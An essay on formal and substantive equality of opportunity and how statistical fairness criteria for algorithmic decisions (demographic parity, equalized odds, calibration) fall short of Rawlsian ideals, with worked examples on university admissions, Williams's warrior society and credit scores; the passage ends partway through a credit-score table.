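# Formal and Substantive Equality of Opportunity in Algorithmic Decisions: What the Technical Criteria Can Achieve

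## The two ideals and the statistical tests of fairness

Equality of opportunity is the principle that people may end up with unequal jobs, incomes and honours, provided that the competition for them was fair. Equality of outcome, by contrast, requires that people end up with the same amount of some good. People across the political spectrum endorse equality of opportunity, partly because the phrase covers several ideals with very different requirements. Banks, universities, hospitals and public agencies now use statistical models to rank and select people. In the past decade, computer scientists have proposed formulas that a model must satisfy to treat groups fairly, one of which is called "equality of opportunity".

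Suppose a university has one place left on its mathematics degree and two applicants. (The example is adapted from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*.) The university wants whichever student will be the better mathematician at the end of the course. Ines went to an expensive school with specialist teachers. She is better at mathematics than Jonah today and will very probably still be better in three years. Jonah has as much native talent and has worked as hard, but his school could not find a teacher for the advanced class. Nobody has cheated, and both sets of grades are accurate. Under formal equality of opportunity, Ines should get the place and Jonah has no complaint, but substantive equality of opportunity has not been met, because Jonah never had a fair chance to become the better candidate.

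Defenders of the two ideals disagree about Ines only because her grades are accurate. If her school had merely coached her into grades that overstated her qualifications, she would not be the best qualified applicant by the university's own standard, and both sides would want a better test.

### Formal equality of opportunity

Philosophers tend to sort versions of equality of opportunity by how many obstacles each one treats as unfair. The weakest version requires only that no law or coercion keep anyone out. A statute that bars women from the army violates it, and so do threats against women who apply, but little else does. A stronger version adds that people must be able to find out that a competition exists, and that gatekeepers may not invent technical hurdles to shut a group out, as happened in the United States with literacy tests and with clauses that denied people the vote unless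 their grandfathers had voted. A still stronger version also forbids nepotism and direct discrimination by race, sex or religion. The last version adds a positive rule that the best qualified should win, an idea long known as "careers open to talents".

Formal equality of opportunity holds when positions are open to all applicants and go to the best qualified, judged only on relevant qualifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the second requirement a separate name, "meritocratic". *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) includes it in the formal doctrine, which is the more useful definition when an algorithm makes the selection.

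Janet Radcliffe Richards argues that the rule about merit is unconnected to the rules against exclusion. Andrew Mason replies that nobody can say which discrimination is unfair without some account of what a legitimate qualification is. Mason's point looks right for algorithms, since a model cannot rank candidates without a definition of a good one.

Most of the difficulty lies in that definition. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), a paper on algorithms and egalitarian theory, contrasts a substantive alternative with formal equality, which rests on the maxim that people who are alike in a relevant respect should be treated alike. The maxim doesn't specify which respects are relevant. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an employer who hires whoever will accept the lowest pay can be perfectly consistent, though few people would call the result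 a meritocracy. Similarly, a restaurant owner in a town full of racists might want a waiter that customers will come back for. The owner may harbour no prejudice, yet by this standard any minority applicant is less "qualified". A defender of formal equality therefore has to judge the qualification itself and cannot just accept whatever the selector wants.

Defenders of the formal ideal can differ over prediction from group membership. Suppose sex predicted performance in some job and using it would save an employer money. A person who values open competition for its own sake will object that good candidates lose their chance because of their group. Someone who cares only that the best candidate wins has a weaker objection, that sex is an imperfect guide and a closer look at each applicant would work better.

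### Substantive equality of opportunity

Substantive equality of opportunity is a family of views on which competition must be open and people must also have had a fair chance to develop the qualifications a position requires. In Bernard Williams's warrior society, the standard example of why open competition may not be enough, anyone may compete to be a warrior but only the rich eat well enough to win. Khan and colleagues call what is missing developmental opportunity, meaning access to the schooling, training and experience people need to turn talent into qualifications.

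The best-known member of the family is the philosopher John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. It requires that positions be open to all on merit, as under the formal ideal, and that people "at the same level of talent and ability" who show "the same willingness to use them" have "the same prospects of success regardless of their initial place in the social system". Scanlon quotes this wording from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) in his 2013 lecture *Equality of Opportunity*. Rawls later replaced the closing phrase with one about social class of origin. The principle allows success to vary with talent and with ambition, meaning a person's willingness to develop and use a talent, but not with parents' money.

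Economists have turned this into a formula, which Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, carry over to machine learning ("ML"). Let c stand for a person's circumstances, such as class of origin, and let e stand for everything that may legitimately make a difference, here talent and ambition. Economists call e "effort", which is misleading, because it includes native gifts. Let F(u | c, e) be the share of people with circumstances c and effort e who end up with a benefit of u or less. Fair equality of opportunity requires, for every u, every e and any two circumstances c and c′:

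F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

The equation holds only if people with the same talent and ambition (e) have the same distribution of results, whatever their family background (c). Ines and Jonah have the same e but different c, so the equation fails if applicants like her regularly get in and applicants like him do not.

The formula works only if e belongs to the person and does not depend on c. This is a very strong assumption, because class shapes both how far a talent develops and how hard children try. As Scanlon notes, Rawls held that willingness to make an effort depends on happy family and social circumstances, so that a child who gives up because of a bad home has not had fair opportunity. Counting only native talent and native disposition would avoid this problem, but native talent is hard to measure and is not what selectors ordinarily mean by a qualification. For example, a tall,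 superbly coordinated person who has never played basketball is no better qualified for the team than a less gifted person who has trained for years.

Two further limits come from Rawls's own text. He conceded that society can realise the principle only imperfectly as long as some form of the family exists, since parents differ in what they give their children. He also wrote about class, whereas most work on algorithms compares people by race or sex. Several philosophers would extend the principle. Susan Moller Okin, for example, argued that the unequal division of work in the home limits women's opportunities as surely as poverty does. Anyone who applies Rawls's principle to race or sex relies on an extension of this kind.

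Luck egalitarianism goes further than Rawls by holding that no unchosen factor, including native talent, should leave some people worse off than others. Ronald Dworkin supplied the central distinction between "option luck", which follows from a deliberate gamble, and "brute luck", which does not. A person who loses money on shares has bad option luck, while a person struck by a meteorite or born with little aptitude for mathematics has bad brute luck. Because the view concerns how whole lives go, it can allow unequal chances at a particular job if overall prospects are equal. Equal odds are not enough to satisfy it, since a lottery that made some people rich and others destitute would produce inequalities nobody chose. But circumstances shape choices. A poor teenager who turns down university because her sick mother needs medicine now has in a sense made a choice, but it should hardly count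 against her for life. The economist John Roemer tried to address this problem by measuring effort as a person's rank among others in similar circumstances.

### A rule for selectors, or a condition of society

So far, "equality of opportunity" has had two senses. It can be a rule for whoever hands out positions, such as a rule about which facts an admissions officer should weigh and which to ignore. It can also be a condition of a whole society, such as class not limiting anyone's prospects. Philosophers call the first sense deontic and the second telic.

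A society can meet either ideal without meeting the other. Suppose employers of every race in a country discriminate against the other races, but the effects happen to balance out, so that no citizen's overall chances are worse than another's. This society meets the substantive ideal even though nearly every employer violates the formal one. More realistically, a country could have scrupulous employers and terrible schools for the poor, and so meet the formal ideal but not the substantive one. Rawls required both open competition on merit, which binds selectors, and a fair chance, which is a condition of the society around them.

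The distinction matters for algorithms because an algorithm acts at the point of selection. It receives a file about Jonah at eighteen and returns a score. It cannot provide the mathematics teacher his school lacked. Khan and colleagues point out that by the time an automated system makes its decision, it is too late to give people opportunities to build qualifications. *Relative notions of fairness* likewise treats the Rawlsian ideal as a matter of how society designs its basic institutions, such as how it funds schools, and hardly as a matter of decision-making at all.

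The selector still has a choice to make. Some philosophers hold that choosing the best qualified is appropriate only where candidates have had equal chances to qualify, and that where they have not, a selector might give less weight to some of the advantages in a candidate's file. The same chapter describes a "middle view" of this sort, on which universities and employers should assess people partly as they would have been under fairer conditions. But taken all the way, this view would have a bank lend a large sum to someone who cannot repay it but could have in a juster world. It also moves the cost of past unfairness from the taxpayer to the bank. University admission is an easier case because a place is itself a developmental opportunity, which makes whoever gets it better qualified for the next competition. A selector therefore has some influence over the fairness of later contests, but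 only through its choice of whom to admit.

### Why people value each ideal

Scanlon defends formal equality by asking what justifies unequal positions, and rejects the more obvious argument that the best candidates deserve to win. On his account, unequal positions need a justification, and the usual one is that everyone benefits, or the institution serves its purpose better, when people with particular abilities hold them. If surgeons' high pay and authority are justified by the good that skilled surgeons do, handing surgical posts to the chief executive's nephews removes the reason for having such posts. Merit in this sense means whatever qualities serve the position's purpose, which can include more than test scores. A medical school may reasonably prefer applicants who will practise in the countryside if the countryside lacks doctors.

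Scanlon acknowledges that this argument may not capture everything. If many candidates are equally good and all the winners turn out to be friends of people in power, the posts still serve their purpose, yet the losers seem to have a grievance. The argument also leaves open how carefully a selector must assess applicants. Reading files carefully costs money, and efficiency alone would let an employer stop once the cost outweighs the gain, but fairness to the applicants may require more. Racial discrimination also involves a wrong beyond the waste of talent, because it marks people as inferior.

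Scanlon gives two reasons for the substantive ideal. The first is that people cannot avoid taking part in a competitive economy, so society owes each of them a reasonable start. The economist James Buchanan, usually considered a libertarian, wrote that when there is "only one game in town" everyone must have a fair chance of playing it. The second is that everyone has a strong personal interest in discovering what they are good at and deciding what to do with it, whether or not the talent pays.

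These reasons lead to different demands. The personal reason supports a claim like the one to medical care, which a society can meet by providing enough for everyone, even if the rich buy more. The competitive reason supports a claim more like the one to a lawyer in a civil suit, where how much is enough depends on what the other side can afford. If rich parents keep spending more, the standard for everyone else keeps rising.

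Scanlon sees a possible solution. When he reads graduate applications in philosophy, he often thinks he can tell that one candidate has learned more but another is more promising. If selectors could always distinguish promise from prior learning, good basic schooling for all would be enough, and the extra lessons of the rich would do no harm. This solution depends on a factual assumption about what selectors can detect, which Scanlon does not claim to have established.

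Friedrich Hayek rejected the substantive ideal. He saw no more reason to object to inherited wealth than to inherited genes, since a child has earned neither. Luck egalitarians accept the comparison but conclude that both are objectionable. Rawls's position lies between them, and both sides can ask him why class should count as unfair while talent does not.

### Labels, proxies and base rates

A predictive model learns from records of past cases. Each person's record contains features, X, such as school grades and test scores, and a label, Y, which is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. In the mathematics example, Y = 1 could mean that a student finished the degree with good marks, and Y = 0 that the student did not. A separate variable, A, marks each person's group. The model produces a prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), and here Ŷ = 1 means that the university admits the applicant.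 Many models first compute a score, R, and the university then admits everyone whose score is above some threshold.

The label is rarely the thing the selector cares about. Good marks are a proxy for mathematical ability, a measured quantity that takes the place of one nobody can measure directly. Proxies can go wrong for some groups more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of crime prediction, where researchers want to know who has committed crimes and settle for who has been arrested. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, arrests overstate crime there, and the model learns the overstatement. (Writers on discrimination also use "proxy" for a feature that gives away a person's group, as a postcode can give away race. That is a different problem, and it comes up under blindness below.)

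The base rate is the share of a group for whom Y = 1. Base rates often differ between groups, and explaining why requires knowledge of the data-generating process, the whole chain of social causes and acts of measurement that produced the recorded data. In the case of arrest records, the chain goes wrong at the measurement stage, but it can also go wrong much earlier. Past discrimination has left the average Black American with less wealth and income than the average white American, and a bank's records of this may be completely accurate. A lending model that is given no data on race will still score Black applicants lower on average. The same distinction applies to Ines and Jonah. Grades that overstated Ines's ability would be a measurement error, whereas her real superiority is a result of past inequality, accurately recorded.

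### The criteria, with a table of counts

In the formulas below, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability of admission among people in group 0. Any further conditions after the bar limit the comparison to people who also meet them. The definitions follow *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) and the textbook chapter *Classification*.

- Blindness, also known as fairness through unawareness: Ŷ = f(X), where X leaves out A. The model may not take group membership as an input.
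- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The university admits the same share of each group.
- Equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). Among applicants who would succeed, the same share gets in from each group.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and also for y = 0. The university must equalise true positive rates and, in addition, false positive rates, which are the shares admitted among applicants who would not succeed.
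- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r. A given score goes with the same frequency of success in each group.

Hardt and colleagues named the third of these "equal opportunity", and the name is still used. Ten years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the comparison of true positive rates as machine learning's translation of the philosophers' ideal. Naming the test after true positive rates instead leaves open whether the translation is a good one.

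To illustrate the differences, suppose a university has a hundred applicants from well-funded schools (group 0) and a hundred from poorly funded ones (group 1). Suppose also that we know how every applicant would do on the course, though a real university never learns this about the people it rejects.

| | Would succeed, admitted | Would succeed, rejected | Would not succeed, admitted | Would not succeed, rejected |
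|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The base rates are 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. The university admits 50 of the 100 applicants from group 0 and 32 of the 100 from group 1, so demographic parity fails. Equalized odds holds because the true positive rate is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 and 16 out of 20) and the false positive rate is 20% in both (10 out of 50 and 16 out of 80). If we treat the decision as a score with two values, calibration fails, because 80% of those admitted from group 0 would succeed (40 out of 50), compared with 50% of those admitted from group 1 (16 out of 32).

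Better engineering would not have removed that last failure. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of admitted applicants who succeed is then

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Equalized odds makes t and f the same for both groups. If p differs and the model admits at least some applicants who would succeed, the result can be equal only when f = 0, meaning the model admits no unsuitable applicants. The same calculation for rejected applicants shows that t must also be 1. So when base rates differ, only a perfect model can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration.

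This result became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders could answer that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both observations as correct, since the two groups had different recorded base rates and the tool was far from perfect.

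Demographic parity can also conflict with perfect prediction. A perfect predictor in the table would admit 50 applicants from group 0 and 20 from group 1, which demographic parity forbids. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and they chose their own criterion so that perfect prediction always satisfies it. They also object that demographic parity allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages match. How much the first objection matters depends on whether Y should be the standard, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

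Blindness is the only criterion on the list that no one can check from the table, because it concerns the model's inputs. It may also have little effect, because a model trained without A can reconstruct it from the other features and make essentially the same decisions. *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories. In the United States, visiting a particular website may be only slightly more common among women, but a few hundred such differences together identify a person's sex quite reliably.

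The remaining four criteria depend only on the joint statistics of group, label and score or decision. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, those statistics are the eight counts in the table. This makes the criteria easy to audit but limits what an audit can find. If the university deterred a random half of group 1 from applying, every number in the second row would halve and every rate would stay the same, but few people would call the university fair. The counts also cannot distinguish an admissions office that marks down group 1 out of spite from one that accurately records the effects of poor schools on its applicants. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and prove that situations with different causal structures can produce identical statistics.

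Telling such cases apart requires a claim about causes, which counterfactual fairness includes. A decision meets this criterion if, according to a stated causal model, it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

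## The warrior society: a fair contest after unequal training

The statistical criteria compare applicants as they are on the day of selection, and the warrior society shows what this comparison leaves out. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, whose duties require physical strength. Warriors have always come from a few wealthy families. Reformers replace this custom with a competition open to everyone, but the wealthy families still provide nearly all the warriors, because poverty has left everyone else too undernourished to win. When the reformers protest, the wealthy reply that the rules exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

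Williams thought this answer feeble and called the supposed equality of opportunity "quite empty", because everyone in the society knows that poverty causes hunger and hunger causes weakness, and the society could do something about it. He concluded more generally that selection falls short of equality of opportunity if some sections of society do much worse than others because of a disadvantage that reform could remove. He faulted the British eleven-plus examination by this test, since it controlled entry to academic grammar schools and favoured the children of professionals. In his view, examiners who apply the same standard to Smith, who grew up in good conditions, and to Jones, who grew up in bad but curable ones, treat Jones's conditions as part of him rather than as part of what society has done to him.

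It is hard to say when unequal training has been fully corrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the example by making sword skills part of the competition. Feeding the poor is then not enough, because only the schools of the rich teach swordsmanship. If every school starts to teach it, wealthy parents can hire private tutors. Williams himself wondered whether the same reasoning should apply to inherited differences, and luck egalitarians extend it to them.

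The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin (2014), whose book *Bottlenecks* makes heavy use of the example, retells the story in *What is equal opportunity?* with two hereditary castes and a contest at the age of sixteen. The warriors' children are better fed, healthier and more confident, and they have in effect been training for the contest all their lives. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) have an algorithm make the decision. It receives the results of a competition in athletic ability, endurance, bravery and strategy, and it chooses warriors using only features relevant to success in battle. Caste is not an input, but the scores still reflect a mix of talent, hard work and upbringing that is hard to separate.

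### A perfect test

We can check this algorithm against the criteria with a numerical example. Suppose 200 warrior-born youths and 800 commoners compete for 200 posts. Half of each group has a native talent for fighting, and everyone is equally ambitious. All the warrior-born have been trained, but only a quarter of the commoners have, and that share is the same for talented and untalented commoners. A youth needs both talent and training to be fit to fight.

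| | Talented, trained (fit) | Talented, untrained | Untalented, trained | Untalented, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior-born | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Commoners | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |

There are 200 fit youths for 200 posts, so a perfect test selects exactly those. If we take fitness as the label Y, the test satisfies three of the criteria:

- Blindness holds because the test measures fitness and ignores caste.
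- Equalized odds holds because the test selects 100% of the fit and 0% of the unfit in both groups.
- Calibration holds because everyone who passes is fit and everyone who fails is unfit, whichever group they come from.

Yet the test selects 50% of the warrior-born (100 out of 200) and 12.5% of the commoners (100 out of 800). Among talented youths, the warrior-born are certain to get a post, while commoners have a 25% chance (100 out of 400). Talent and ambition are the same in the two groups, so Rawls's principle requires these chances to be equal, but they differ by a factor of four.

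This society is much more open than Williams's, since half its new warriors are commoners by birth. An official could truthfully call that a success and certify that the test is unbiased.

The criteria do not detect the problem because they are applied with fitness as the label. If talent were the label, the true positive rates would be 100% and 25%, and the contest would fail the requirement of equal rates by a wide margin. But someone would first have to find a way to observe talent in people who have never trained.

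The assumption of equal ambition also makes the test look more effective than it would otherwise. Fishkin describes a girl in Florida who could have become an Olympic skier if she had grown up in Utah with parents who skied. She never formed that ambition, so nobody thwarted it. Talented commoners like her would not apply, so the rates would not count them, just as they did not count the people whom the university deterred from applying.

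### Equal shares for each group

Demographic parity is the one statistical criterion that the perfect test violates, so a reformer might impose it. There are posts for 20% of all the youths, so parity gives 40 to the warrior-born and 160 to the commoners. The army ranks each group by fitness. The 100 fit warrior-born youths are all equally fit, so they draw lots for their 40 posts. All 100 fit commoners get in, and the army fills the remaining 60 posts by a lottery among the 700 unfit commoners.

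| Chance of a post | Perfect test | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Talented warrior-born | 100% | 40% |
| Talented commoners, trained | 100% | 100% |
| Talented commoners, untrained | 0% | 8.6% |
| Untalented warrior-born | 0% | 0% |
| Untalented commoners | 0% | 8.6% |

Among equally talented people, trained commoners now have a 100% chance of selection, the warrior-born 40% and untrained commoners 8.6%. The widest gap is among talented commoners, only a quarter of whom had training. Talent does not improve an untrained commoner's chance, because the lottery gives the same chance to commoners with no talent. The army is also weaker, because it turns away 60 fit warrior-born youths and takes 60 people who cannot fight.

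A talented commoner now has an average chance of 31%, not far from the 40% of a talented warrior-born youth. Moving eight more posts from the warrior-born to the commoners would bring both averages to about 32%. Equal true positive rates would then hold almost exactly, even with talent as the label. But a talented commoner's chance would still be 100% with training and less than 10% without it. A better label therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because the criterion compares averages for two groups, while Rawls's principle concerns each person's prospects given their talent and ambition.

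A society that trained everyone would have 500 fit youths for the 200 posts. If they drew lots, each would have a 40% chance, and on average 40 posts would go to the warrior-born and 160 to commoners. Demographic parity imposes the same group totals as this fair society, but its quota gives the posts to different people. The quota mainly benefits commoners who already had training, none of whom would have been sure of a post in the fair society.

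### Correcting a test that underestimates a group

The example so far has assumed a perfect test, but real tests have faults. Fishkin uses the term "formal-plus" equality of opportunity for the view that selectors should correct the faults that disadvantage a group. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a formal-plus selector as giving "compensatory bonus points" to people whose future performance the test predictably underestimates. The selector still aims to find the best warriors, and the bonus makes the prediction more accurate.

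Jain and colleagues mention that such a fault could arise if warrior parents coach their children for the test, which could raise scores by more than it raises performance in battle. Suppose 40 unfit warrior-born youths pass because of coaching, and 40 fit commoners fail because they have never seen such a test. The army then selects 70% of the warrior-born and 7.5% of the commoners, and a talented commoner has a 15% chance of selection. Suitable bonus points would reverse all 80 mistakes. Both the army and the commoners would gain, and a defender of purely formal equality would have no reason to object.

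But a complete correction gives the same result as the perfect test, 50% against 12.5%. A talented commoner's chance rises from 15% to 25%, and no higher. The warriors' children really are the best future warriors, not just because of some artefact of the test, and Fishkin is explicit that this is the point of the example. Everything they received in childhood made them better, so bonus points for the 300 talented but untrained commoners would make the prediction less accurate.

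Khan and colleagues equate formal-plus with equal error rates, particularly equal true positive rates, and the ordinary formal view with calibration. This seems doubtful, because a test that underestimates a group, so that its members go on to do better than their scores predict, is miscalibrated. With the coached test, only 71% of the warrior-born who pass are fit (100 out of 140), compared with all of the commoners who pass. Error rates also differ between the groups. A perfect correction fixes both the miscalibration and the unequal error rates. An imperfect correction can't fix both when base rates differ, and Fishkin's stated aim of accurate prediction would then favour calibration.

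### Fair contests and fair life chances

The 2022 paper sorts views of equal opportunity by two questions. The first is whether a view requires only fair contests, as the formal ideal does, or also fair life chances, as the substantive ideals do. The second is whether it is backward-looking, concerned with what people have already done or suffered, or forward-looking, concerned with what they will do.

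| | Looks backward | Looks forward |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | Formal: reward the qualifications people have | Formal-plus: predict performance without errors that follow group lines |
| Fair life chances | Luck egalitarian: correct for past luck, then reward effort | Rawls: give equally talented people equal prospects from now on |

Both views in the top row would approve of the perfect test, which measures present fitness and predicts future fighting equally well. This complicates Khan and colleagues' interpretation of the mathematical conflict between calibration and equal error rates as a moral conflict between rewarding the past and predicting the future. They say the conflict arises when people have not had fair life chances. Life chances in the warrior society are very unfair, yet the perfect test rewards the past and predicts the future, so the conflict also requires a test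 that makes mistakes.

For the luck egalitarian entry, Khan and colleagues use Roemer's measure of effort, which ranks each person only within a "type", a group of people in similar circumstances. If the types are the two castes, this is the scheme of equal shares described above, with the same gap between trained and untrained commoners. To narrow that gap, the army could treat trained and untrained commoners as separate types and select 20% of each of the three types. A talented youth of either caste would then have a 40% chance with training and a 20% chance without it. These chances are much closer, but only 80 of the 200 new warriors would be fit to fight. The remaining inequality arises because all 600 untrained commoners are equally unfit, so ranking them reveals nothing about their talent. Real records usually contain some information about the talent of poorly prepared people, and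 ranking within types works better the more they contain.

Khan and colleagues illustrate the Rawlsian entry with two college applicants, Alice and Bob, who score at the same percentile within their own groups, although Alice's group scores lower. A luck egalitarian college would admit both. A Rawlsian college would also give Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because otherwise she would have to work much harder than Bob to do as well on the course. In the warrior society, this would mean choosing some untrained commoners and training them before the first battle. The selector would still have to know who is talented, and treating equal percentiles as equal talent assumes that everyone in a group had the same preparation.

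The 2022 paper criticises Heidari and colleagues for matching Rawls's principle with statistical criteria that apply to a single decision. The numbers support this criticism. Khan and colleagues' own 2021 paper had listed demographic parity and equalized odds as the usual translations of Rawls into machine learning, and noted that these assume equal talent and motivation across groups. The warrior society example stipulates that equality. The perfect test then satisfies equalized odds and the quota satisfies demographic parity, but neither gives equally talented people equal prospects.

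### Before and after the contest

Khan and colleagues say that formal equality has two problems. In the "before" problem, people can turn privilege into qualifications ahead of a contest. In the "after" problem, the winners get jobs or university places that prepare them for the next contest, while the losers fall further behind.

In the warrior society, the after problem also affects the next generation. The 100 successful commoners join the warrior caste, so their children will have training. The children of the 300 talented commoners who missed out will have a one in four chance of training. If every adult has one child, talent is again evenly spread, and nobody reforms the training, the next contest will have the same numbers, and being born a warrior will be as large an advantage as before, although some families will have changed places.

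The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a related process "discrimination laundering". American law forbids employers to discriminate in on-the-job training, but allows them to prefer people who are more skilled because they received more training. Khan and colleagues use the example of an investment bank where managers give women smaller portfolios, fewer responsibilities and slower promotions. The bank then holds an open competition for a senior post, and men tend to win it on their records. After a few rounds, the difference in qualifications appears to explain the whole result and hides the original discrimination. A model trained on the bank's files could accurately predict that people with large portfolios do better in senior posts, but the discrimination that gave men larger portfolios happened before the data were recorded.

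Fishkin, as quoted by Jain and colleagues, thinks this creates a direct conflict between rewarding performance and equalising opportunity. If each success brings richer opportunities, the opportunities children have in early childhood, before there is any performance worth rewarding, matter most.

### Opening more routes to success

Rawls conceded that the family is an obstacle to equalising those early opportunities, and Fishkin doubts that anyone could equalise them. No decent state would force all parents to raise their children alike. Even if the state raised every child in an orphanage, as in Plato's *Republic*, one child would need glasses and another an aide to help them concentrate, and it isn't clear what "equal" opportunities for them would be. Interviewed on The Inequality Podcast (2025), Fishkin also criticised Rawls's formula, saying that talent and effort "turn out to be inseparable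 from circumstances of birth". If he is right, the columns of the table above separate talent from training in a way that nobody could observe, even in principle.

Fishkin instead asks why the society has only one prize. Every rule considered so far, including universal training, leaves 800 of the 1,000 youths with nothing. In *Bottlenecks*, written for a Brookings series on his book, he makes the same complaint about a completely fair test at age eighteen that decides who will ever get the best jobs. A "bottleneck", in his terms, is any narrow place that people must pass through to reach a wide range of opportunities. A university degree is one if most good jobs require it, and so is fluency in the dominant language. A society can help people through a bottleneck, for instance by teaching the language, or around it, by creating good jobs that do not require the language.

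He calls the resulting ideal "opportunity pluralism," and it has four parts. People should hold a variety of values and goals. As few goods as possible should depend on outranking other people. Many paths should lead to each valued role. Many different institutions, rather than a single authority, should decide who gets what. Whether places can be added depends on the good. Williams had already distinguished goods that are scarce by nature, such as positions of command, from those that are scarce only because there is not enough to go around. The podcast's host, the economist Steven Durlauf, remarked that arguments about who gets into Yale or Chicago seldom mention that both could be substantially larger.

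Fishkin rates bottlenecks on their legitimacy and severity. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities a requirement affects (pervasiveness) and whether it is an absolute bar or just a preference (strictness). The warrior test has the highest possible severity. Jain and colleagues apply the scheme to algorithms and argue that a severe bottleneck can call for intervention even when it is legitimate. They worry most about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or data.

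If three employers use the same scores and each reject 80 of the same 100 applicants, the same 80 people are rejected three times and the other 20 get three offers each. If the employers' decisions were statistically independent, only about 51 people would be rejected by all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Each employer is equally selective in both cases, and an audit of any one of them would find no difference.

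Jain and colleagues argue that the only necessary kind of variety is in who ends up with real chances. Varying the models' components, the features they use, the surrounding procedures or the decision-makers is valuable as a means to that. A hundred different models that favour the same few people would achieve nothing. They imagine a rich society with a single algorithm that rewards 99% of people and excludes a different 1% each year, and they count this as the pluralism that matters. They also recommend some randomness in selection where predictions are uncertain, and sector-wide audits by regulators. A firm that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history may see no harm in it, and only someone who can see all the firms' decisions will notice that people who stopped work to look after a child cannot get a job anywhere.

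This adds to the criteria, none of which compares one selector with another. But independence between models is hard to achieve when the same deprivation affects every qualification. In Williams's original story, the poor are weak from hunger. Opening careers for scribes and craftsmen would help those whose hands and minds hunger had not harmed, but it would do much less for the rest. Pluralism makes failing one test less damaging, but people who never had schooling or enough food may still fail most of the others.

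### Objections to pluralism

Some critics doubt that the problem is as big as Fishkin suggests. Brookings' *Bottlenecks, What Bottlenecks?* argues that the United States is not a "Big Test" society. South Korea, China and France come closer, since a single examination there governs entry to the most prestigious universities. This describes American institutions fairly, and Fishkin himself praises the variety of American colleges. But shared software could narrow that variety even if nobody decides to create a national test. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same service to screen applicants. Companies that share a supplier may still use different models, so the figure shows a risk but does not measure how often several companies reject the same people.

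Brookings' *Statism and Status* objects to the remedies. It argues that if an employer believes every job in the firm requires English and officials disagree, the burden of proof should be on the officials. Fishkin partly answers this, since he also opposes letting the government set up all the competitions. But somebody still has to decide which requirements are bottlenecks worth loosening, and his account of legitimacy gives little help. In *Joseph Fishkin*, a review of the book, Albertsen (2015) points out that Fishkin calls a bottleneck legitimate to the extent that it serves goals "we deem to be legitimate", and then adds that legitimate bottlenecks can be a problem too.

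Loosening a bottleneck can also backfire if employers replace one requirement with a worse one. Campaigners persuaded many US jurisdictions to bar employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Khan and colleagues cite field studies which found that employers without this information used race to guess who had a record. This hurt young Black men without records and helped white applicants who had them.

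Other critics question whether pluralism is an alternative to equal opportunity. A reply published by Brookings (2014) argues that the goal was always to make opportunities more equal, which is possible even if perfect equality isn't, and that pluralism is a means to that goal. Albertsen adds that a theory of equal opportunity could require that everyone have a range of opportunities they value. He also finds that Fishkin says little about people who squander their chances, or about how large the rewards of success should be. These objections to the theory seem right, but they don't affect the practical advice about bottlenecks.

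Pluralism does not determine whom a selector should choose. Fishkin accepts that somebody must allocate scarce posts and that some meritocracy is necessary, for instance in choosing surgeons. He advises selectors to find out which of their criteria depend most on past advantages and to rely more on the others. The 600 untrained commoners all get the same fitness score, so to follow this advice the army would need another measure, on which the 300 with talent do better than the 300 without.

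## Credit scores: the criterion named equality of opportunity

Unlike the warrior society's perfect test of who could fight, credit scores are often wrong about who will repay. When a lender relies on them, some people who would have repaid are refused loans, and the lender loses money on some who default. Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing true positive rates partly to shift some of the burden of these errors from disadvantaged groups to the lender. They called their criterion equality of opportunity because it gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

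Race blindness and demographic parity can both fail creditworthy applicants from a small group. A lender that ignores race may still predict badly for the group, because it has few records of its members or because the features it collects are more informative about the majority. Creditworthy members then look like bad risks, and the lender has little financial reason to find out more about them. Demographic parity forces the lender to lend to the group, but not to choose the members who would repay. Equal true positive rates require it to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group. If it can't tell them from defaulters, it must accept more defaulters along with them. The lender can reduce these losses by collecting better data, which an applicant cannot do.

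### Deriving a threshold for each group

Suppose a lender has scores for 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 90% of high scorers, 60% of middle scorers and 20% of low scorers repay, so the score is calibrated.

| | High scorers (would repay) | Middle scorers (would repay) | Low scorers (would repay) | Total who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 600 (540) | 250 (150) | 150 (30) | 720 |
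| Group 1 | 200 (180) | 250 (150) | 550 (110) | 440 |

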